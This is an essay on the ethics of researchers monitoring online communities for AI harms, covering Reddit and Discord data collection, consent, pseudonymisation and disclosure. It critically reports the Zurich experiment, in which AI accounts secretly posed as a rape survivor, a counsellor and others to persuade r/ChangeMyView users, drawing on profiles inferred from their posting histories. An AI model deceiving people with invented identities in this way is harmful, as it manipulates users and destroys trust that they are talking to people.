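Someone who posts on r/ChatGPT about confiding in a chatbot is writing for other users, and probably doesn't expect to appear in a study two years later. Researchers can seldom ask permission first, since Rowe and colleagues, for example, would have had to contact everyone who wrote the 5.7 million Reddit posts in their study. Internet researchers have long disagreed about whether they may use such posts without asking, and people who study AI harms have reached quite different answers.

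### Public posts and consent

Researchers can argue that they don't need a writer's permission to study a post, because the writer chose to publish it, anyone can read it, and the researcher does nothing to the writer. American rules on human-subjects research largely follow this reasoning. They apply when a researcher intervenes in people's lives, interacts with them or obtains private information that identifies them. Dai and colleagues did none of these things on r/ChatGPT, so their university's review board decided the work was not human-subjects research. Rowe and colleagues describe a consensus among such boards that public, pseudonymous posts need no review if they contain nothing that identifies the writer.

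But Rowe and colleagues also acknowledge that a public post is not consent to research. The Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR), an academic society, takes a similar view. It has published three major reports on the subject, the latest in 2019, according to its *Ethics* page. In them, AoIR asks researchers to reconsider possible harm at each stage of a project and to take more care the more vulnerable the people are, but it does not list permitted methods. In the 2012 report, it points out that people may post in a public place and still expect some privacy. In the 2019 report, it accepts that researchers cannot get consent from millions of people and suggests asking the few they want to quote.

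UKRI's *Internet mediated research*, guidance from Britain's main public research funder, says that full ethics review may be appropriate for research on online communities. This is partly because some users, including children, may not understand the implications of what they post, and partly because researchers may come across illegal images, an obvious risk on a board where users trade sexual deepfakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internet Research Ethics* adds that researchers may not fully understand the terms of the sites they study.

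The American test is a poor guide to how much harm exposure could do. A post about a husband's delusions is public, but his employer may never have seen it. A short ethics review seems worthwhile for posts like that, even where no rule requires one.

Researchers can also reduce the risk when they publish. Dupont and colleagues, who had approval from an ethics committee at the Université de Montréal, had a language model replace each forum member's username with a similar one, so readers could still see how members present themselves. Rowe and colleagues paraphrased the posts they cited and released only summaries, which stops anyone finding the writer by pasting a sentence into a search engine. Dai and colleagues wrote their own examples.

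None of this protects people completely. Changing a username helps little if a paper quotes the post word for word and the forum is searchable, and paraphrasing cannot hide a very unusual story from people who know the family. Pseudonyms may also protect people less than they did when review boards formed their view, given Kelsey Piper's report that AI recognised her writing, though she has published far more under her own name than most Reddit users have.

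10a Labs did much less to protect people in its report on safety-removed models. The report names the busiest accounts and gives personal details of one hobbyist, although it describes that person's work on such models as incidental. The company says in a disclaimer that the names were publicly visible and that it did not try to identify anyone. Naming accounts lets other researchers check the counts. But the finding that three accounts made half the copies would be just as informative if the report called them A, B and C, and the company could have given Hugging Face the names privately. Personal details that are harmless on a profile page can make someone look suspect in a report that also covers malware generators.

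Deleted material is a harder problem. Dai and colleagues left out deleted posts, and the web crawl that Rowe and colleagues used also takes account of deletions. Deleting a post is the closest most users can come to withdrawing consent, and researchers should respect it when the post is about loneliness or illness. But if they respected every deletion, an uploader could erase evidence of abuse, and the reporter who traced Civitai's banned models to Hugging Face would have had no list to work from. A monitor could reasonably keep the fingerprint of a deleted model but discard a deleted post about its writer's health.

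### Two collections of Discord messages

In April 2024, 404 Media's *A Spy Site Is Scraping Discord and Selling Users’ Messages* exposed Spy Pet, a website that copied messages from Discord and sold access for as little as $5. The site claimed to be tracking more than 14,000 servers and 600 million users. A customer could look up a person and see what they had written on several servers and which voice channels they had joined. Malwarebytes' *Billions of scraped Discord messages up for sale* (2024) put the total at about four billion messages and reported that the profiles listed people's known aliases. Because Spy Pet placed bots inside servers, it could also archive some that were not public.

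Hardly anyone would defend Spy Pet, but a company that monitors cybercrime forums also copies messages in bulk and charges customers to search them. The important differences are who can search the archive, what they may look for, and whether the archive is organised by subject or by person. Spy Pet sold anyone with cryptocurrency a way to follow individuals.

A research dataset released the next year is harder to judge. *Discord Unveiled* (Aquino, Bento and colleagues, 2025) published 2.05 billion messages from 4.7 million users so that others could study subjects such as moderation, politics and mental health. The messages came from 3,167 servers chosen at random from Discord's public directory, which lets people read a server's public messages without joining. Aquino and colleagues argued that all users had accepted terms under which these servers count as public. On a checklist for authors,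 they marked the question about participant risks and ethics-board approval as not applicable.

404 Media's *Researchers Scrape 2 Billion Discord Messages and Publish Them Online* points out that few people read a website's terms and that many Discord users are teenagers. A 15-year-old who joined a server to talk about a video game did not meaningfully agree to a permanent public archive.

Aquino and colleagues replaced usernames with invented ones and disguised the ID numbers, but they left most of the text, the time of each message and the identity of the server unchanged. Anyone could go to the original server, search for a distinctive sentence and see who wrote it. Each user keeps the same invented name across all servers, so one match could expose everything that person wrote in the collection, which is more than 400 messages for the average user. Aquino and colleagues accept that no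 method can guarantee anonymity. They could have avoided most of this risk by publishing only totals and giving the full text to researchers who had a specific project and an ethics review. The repository later suspended downloads at the request of a conference's programme chairs, but this did not affect copies people already had.

Discord's rules prohibit scraping without written consent. According to Gizmodo's *Researchers Dump 2 Billion Scraped Discord Messages Online*, the company said the project had broken those rules despite the steps taken to protect identities. But Aquino and colleagues say they followed the rules for Discord's programming interface.

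Breaking a company's terms is not always unethical. A ban on scraping protects users, but it also lets the company decide who may look for problems on its own service. Reddit lets OpenAI train models on its users' posts under a commercial agreement, and those users did not individually agree to that either. Smith and colleagues, who compared Reddit posts with overdose deaths, point to a European law that requires the largest platforms to give researchers access to data.

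Data-protection law is a useful guide for researchers who watch these communities. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identifiable person even if that person has published it, and replacing names with pseudonyms does not normally exempt the data. It also applies to organisations outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people in it. Researchers do not always need consent, since a university can often rely on the public interest instead. The law is stricter about information on health, sex life and political opinions, which are common subjects on these forums, but it makes an exception for facts that people have clearly made public themselves. Researchers need not notify everyone individually if that would take disproportionate effort, but they must collect no more data than they need and keep it secure. The law does not cover truly anonymous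 totals, such as the number of new models a month.

Some researchers have become uneasy about their own methods. Greenhalgh (2025), who studies online communities, commented that the Discord dataset would once have been interesting, but that a career built on similar methods now seemed uncomfortably close to surveillance.

### The Zurich experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich went much further than reading posts. Without telling users, moderators or Reddit, they ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people invite others to argue against their opinions. According to The Decoder, the accounts posted 1,783 comments in about four months and received 137 of the awards that users give when a comment changes their mind, or one for every 13 comments. Some accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

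A separate AI system read people's posting histories and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, to make the comments more persuasive. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the researchers falsely stated in this system's prompt that the users had given informed consent.

When the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, the researchers replied that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the subreddit's ban on AI comments, and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. They had checked every comment for harm before posting it. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the university's first response that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate.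 Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell, asked whether members could still trust that they were talking to people.

The university's ethics committee had foreseen some of this and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the outcry, the researchers decided not to publish, and the committee planned stricter reviews, including talks with the communities beforehand.

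The claim that the Zurich study required secrecy is only partly convincing. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), participants agreed at the start that they might see persuasive information, but were not told which conversations would contain it. The research team also received instant alerts about unsafe exchanges. Researchers can therefore study hidden persuasion with people who have agreed to take part, although this design cannot show how people react to a machine they believe is human, which was the question in the Zurich study.

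Partial disclosure is not enough. For *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025), researchers posted on Reddit through accounts whose profiles identified them as research bots but whose comments did not. The researchers admit that some members may not have realised what was going on.

A moderator of r/ChangeMyView told Retraction Watch that the moderators were happy to give researchers data and help, especially if asked beforehand, but that the Zurich team had crossed a line by manipulating members instead of observing them. Most monitoring does not cross that line, because it only observes. However, the Zurich team's profiling of members did not involve posting anything, and a monitor could easily do the same. Smith and colleagues also used posting histories to infer where 1.7 million Reddit users lived, but they analysed the results only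 in aggregate, whereas the Zurich team used its guesses about members on those same members.

*How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the AI accounts' comments, argues that rules based on individual consent overlook harm to a community as a whole. It suggests that future guidelines may need to include consulting the community and banning invented identities in places meant for debate.

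### Joining a closed group under a false name

An observer who joins a Discord server and only reads is not running an experiment. Few people on Discord use their real names, so using a pseudonym is not in itself deceptive. But an observer who makes up an answer when a server asks new members who they are or why they have come is deceiving the members, who may then speak more freely than they would in front of a researcher.

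The best argument for observing a group without asking is that its victims did not consent to anything. A group that trades sexual images of its members' classmates will not admit a researcher who asks permission, and the girls in the pictures may have no other way of finding out. That argument is much weaker for a server where people swap jailbreaks. The moderators might well agree to a researcher's presence, and fear of refusal is not a good reason not to ask. The Discord members who told one another to keep a jailbreak off Reddit had made their wishes fairly clear, and OpenAI could look for the same prompts in its own logs.

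A false identity therefore seems defensible only if there is already evidence of serious harm to outsiders and publicly accessible sources would not be enough. The observer should not encourage members or supply them with anything, and an ethics committee should be able to stop the work, a power the Zurich committee lacked. Even then, long infiltration is better left to the police. British officers need formal authorisation to build a relationship online under a false identity, while academics have no equivalent system.

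Buying the data from somebody else does not remove the problem. Dupont and colleagues got posts from invitation-only criminal forums through Flare, whose staff presumably did not disclose that they were security analysts. Few people will sympathize with the forums' members, but a university committee that approves such a project should still ask how the supplier gained access.

### What monitoring does to the people watched

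People who know outsiders are reading may stop asking useful questions. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell after June 2013, when the press revealed mass surveillance by the American government. Nobody seems to have measured a similar effect on AI forums, and a university study is much less frightening than an intelligence agency. But someone who fears a chatbot is making a relative ill has good reason to want privacy, and may get no advice if the forum no longer feels safe.

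False alarms also matter more when they identify people. In the earlier example of a monitor watching 1,000 topics, if each alert had named one person, the monitor would have wrongly put about 600 people a year under suspicion. People who tinker with open-weight models are especially exposed to this risk, since 10a Labs' classifier labeled no application harmless.

Data can also reach people the researchers never had in mind. Spy Pet's website offered its archive to law enforcement, though it is unclear whether any police force bought it. The United States has asked most visa applicants for their social media usernames since 2019, and in June 2025 it told applicants for student visas to make their profiles public. An official with a searchable archive could find an applicant's old question about an "uncensored" model and mistake curiosity for intent to do harm. There seems to be no public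 record of an immigration authority using an AI-harm dataset this way. Researchers can make such use much harder by not keeping usernames, which a court or agency could otherwise demand.

Some people will leave a forum if they know it is being watched. Smith and colleagues note that Reddit users have discussed moving conversations about drugs to Telegram and WhatsApp, and warn that greater awareness of surveillance could change what people post. These discussions don't show that anyone moved. The better-documented moves followed bans, as when part of r/deepfakes went to MrDeepFakes and members of r/ChatGPTJailbreak turned to Discord. When users move, the monitor loses a source, but the community can lose more. On the Hungarian drug forum, anyone could read a warning about a bad pill, whereas a warning in a private chat would reach only its members.

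### When publicity helps an abuse spread

A public warning can also advertise the thing it warns about. Coverage of WormGPT seems to have spread the brand. Its maker blamed the publicity for the original's closure, but other sellers went on using the name.

Staying silent about a harmful service can be worse than reporting on it. 404 Media's *Spy Site Selling Discord Messages Linked to Kiwi Farms* reports that Discord had known about Spy Pet since at least February 2024, and connects the service to Kiwi Farms, a site notorious for harassment. Discord banned Spy Pet's accounts only in late April, about a week after the first article. The number of servers the site tracked then fell from about 14,000 to zero, according to 404 Media's *Discord Shuts Down Spy Pet Bots That Scraped Sold User Messages*, and the website went offline. Discord may have been preparing to act anyway, but its users had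 spent at least two months unaware that strangers could buy their messages.

Security researchers have a partial solution. When they find a software flaw, they usually tell the company first and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days. A monitor who finds a harmful model could give the hub a similar deadline, though it should be only a few days if the model depicts a real person. The published warning can then describe the scale of the abuse and explain how victims can get images removed, while omitting the tool's name, the search terms and the method. Naming a large company that has failed to act carries less risk, because most abusers already know about a hub like Hugging Face.

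Nobody appears to have measured whether an article about a form of AI abuse makes it more common. Comparing daily uploads or searches in the weeks before and after publication would be a start, but journalists tend to write about abuses that are already growing, so an increase might have happened anyway.

### How much monitoring is justified

The more closely a monitor looks at individuals, the stronger its reasons need to be.

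| What the monitor watches | Best case for | Best case against |
|---|---|---|
| Totals from model hubs | They show trends at almost no risk to anyone | They can miss private victims entirely |
| Open forums | Some harms appear there before anyone else records them | People wrote for each other, often about sensitive subjects |
| Closed groups | The worst abuse may be visible nowhere else | Getting in may take deception, and exposure drives members away |
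| Named individuals | A hub or the police can act only against a particular account | A mistake can ruin an innocent person's reputation |

Using aggregate counts from model hubs needs little justification. The main precaution is to avoid categories so small that they identify a single uploader, or a woman whose face someone has used to train a model.

Open forums are a reasonable source if the monitor is looking for patterns. It can count posts by topic, paraphrase the few it needs as examples, and delete the original text once somebody has checked the alert. This is worth doing because it can reveal trends such as growing emotional reliance, which Dai and colleagues could detect on r/ChatGPT without knowing who anybody was. The fact that posts are public does not justify building profiles of the people who wrote them, because forum readers do not normally see a person's whole history laid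 out and analysed.

A monitor should join a closed group only if it already has evidence of serious harm. The drawback is that a new abuse that begins in a private group may go unnoticed until it spreads beyond it. Without this rule, however, monitors could justify entering almost any private conversation to look for early warnings.

Observers should normally share names only with someone who can check the facts and act on them, such as a hub's moderators or, for a suspected crime, the police. Publishing a name is easier to justify when a company or person sells a harmful service under that name than when a student compresses other people's models as a hobby, even if some of those models are dangerous.

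Working with a forum's moderators would avoid many of these problems. Moderators could agree to the monitoring and help verify alerts, since they know which regulars exaggerate and which posts are jokes. A notice at the top of the forum could explain who is reading, what they record and how to opt out. The monitor could also send its warnings to the members, who are often the first people in danger.

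Some members would post less after reading such a notice, and the monitor would lose some signals. Moderators are unpaid, cannot consent on behalf of every member, and may want to protect the forum's reputation. On a board that exists to make sexual images of private people, the moderators may be among the abusers. Partnership with moderators therefore suits places like r/ChatGPT, a forum for OpenClaw users or a drug-safety website much better than a criminal market. If moderators refuse, a monitor can still count public posts, but it should have a stronger reason before collecting anything more.
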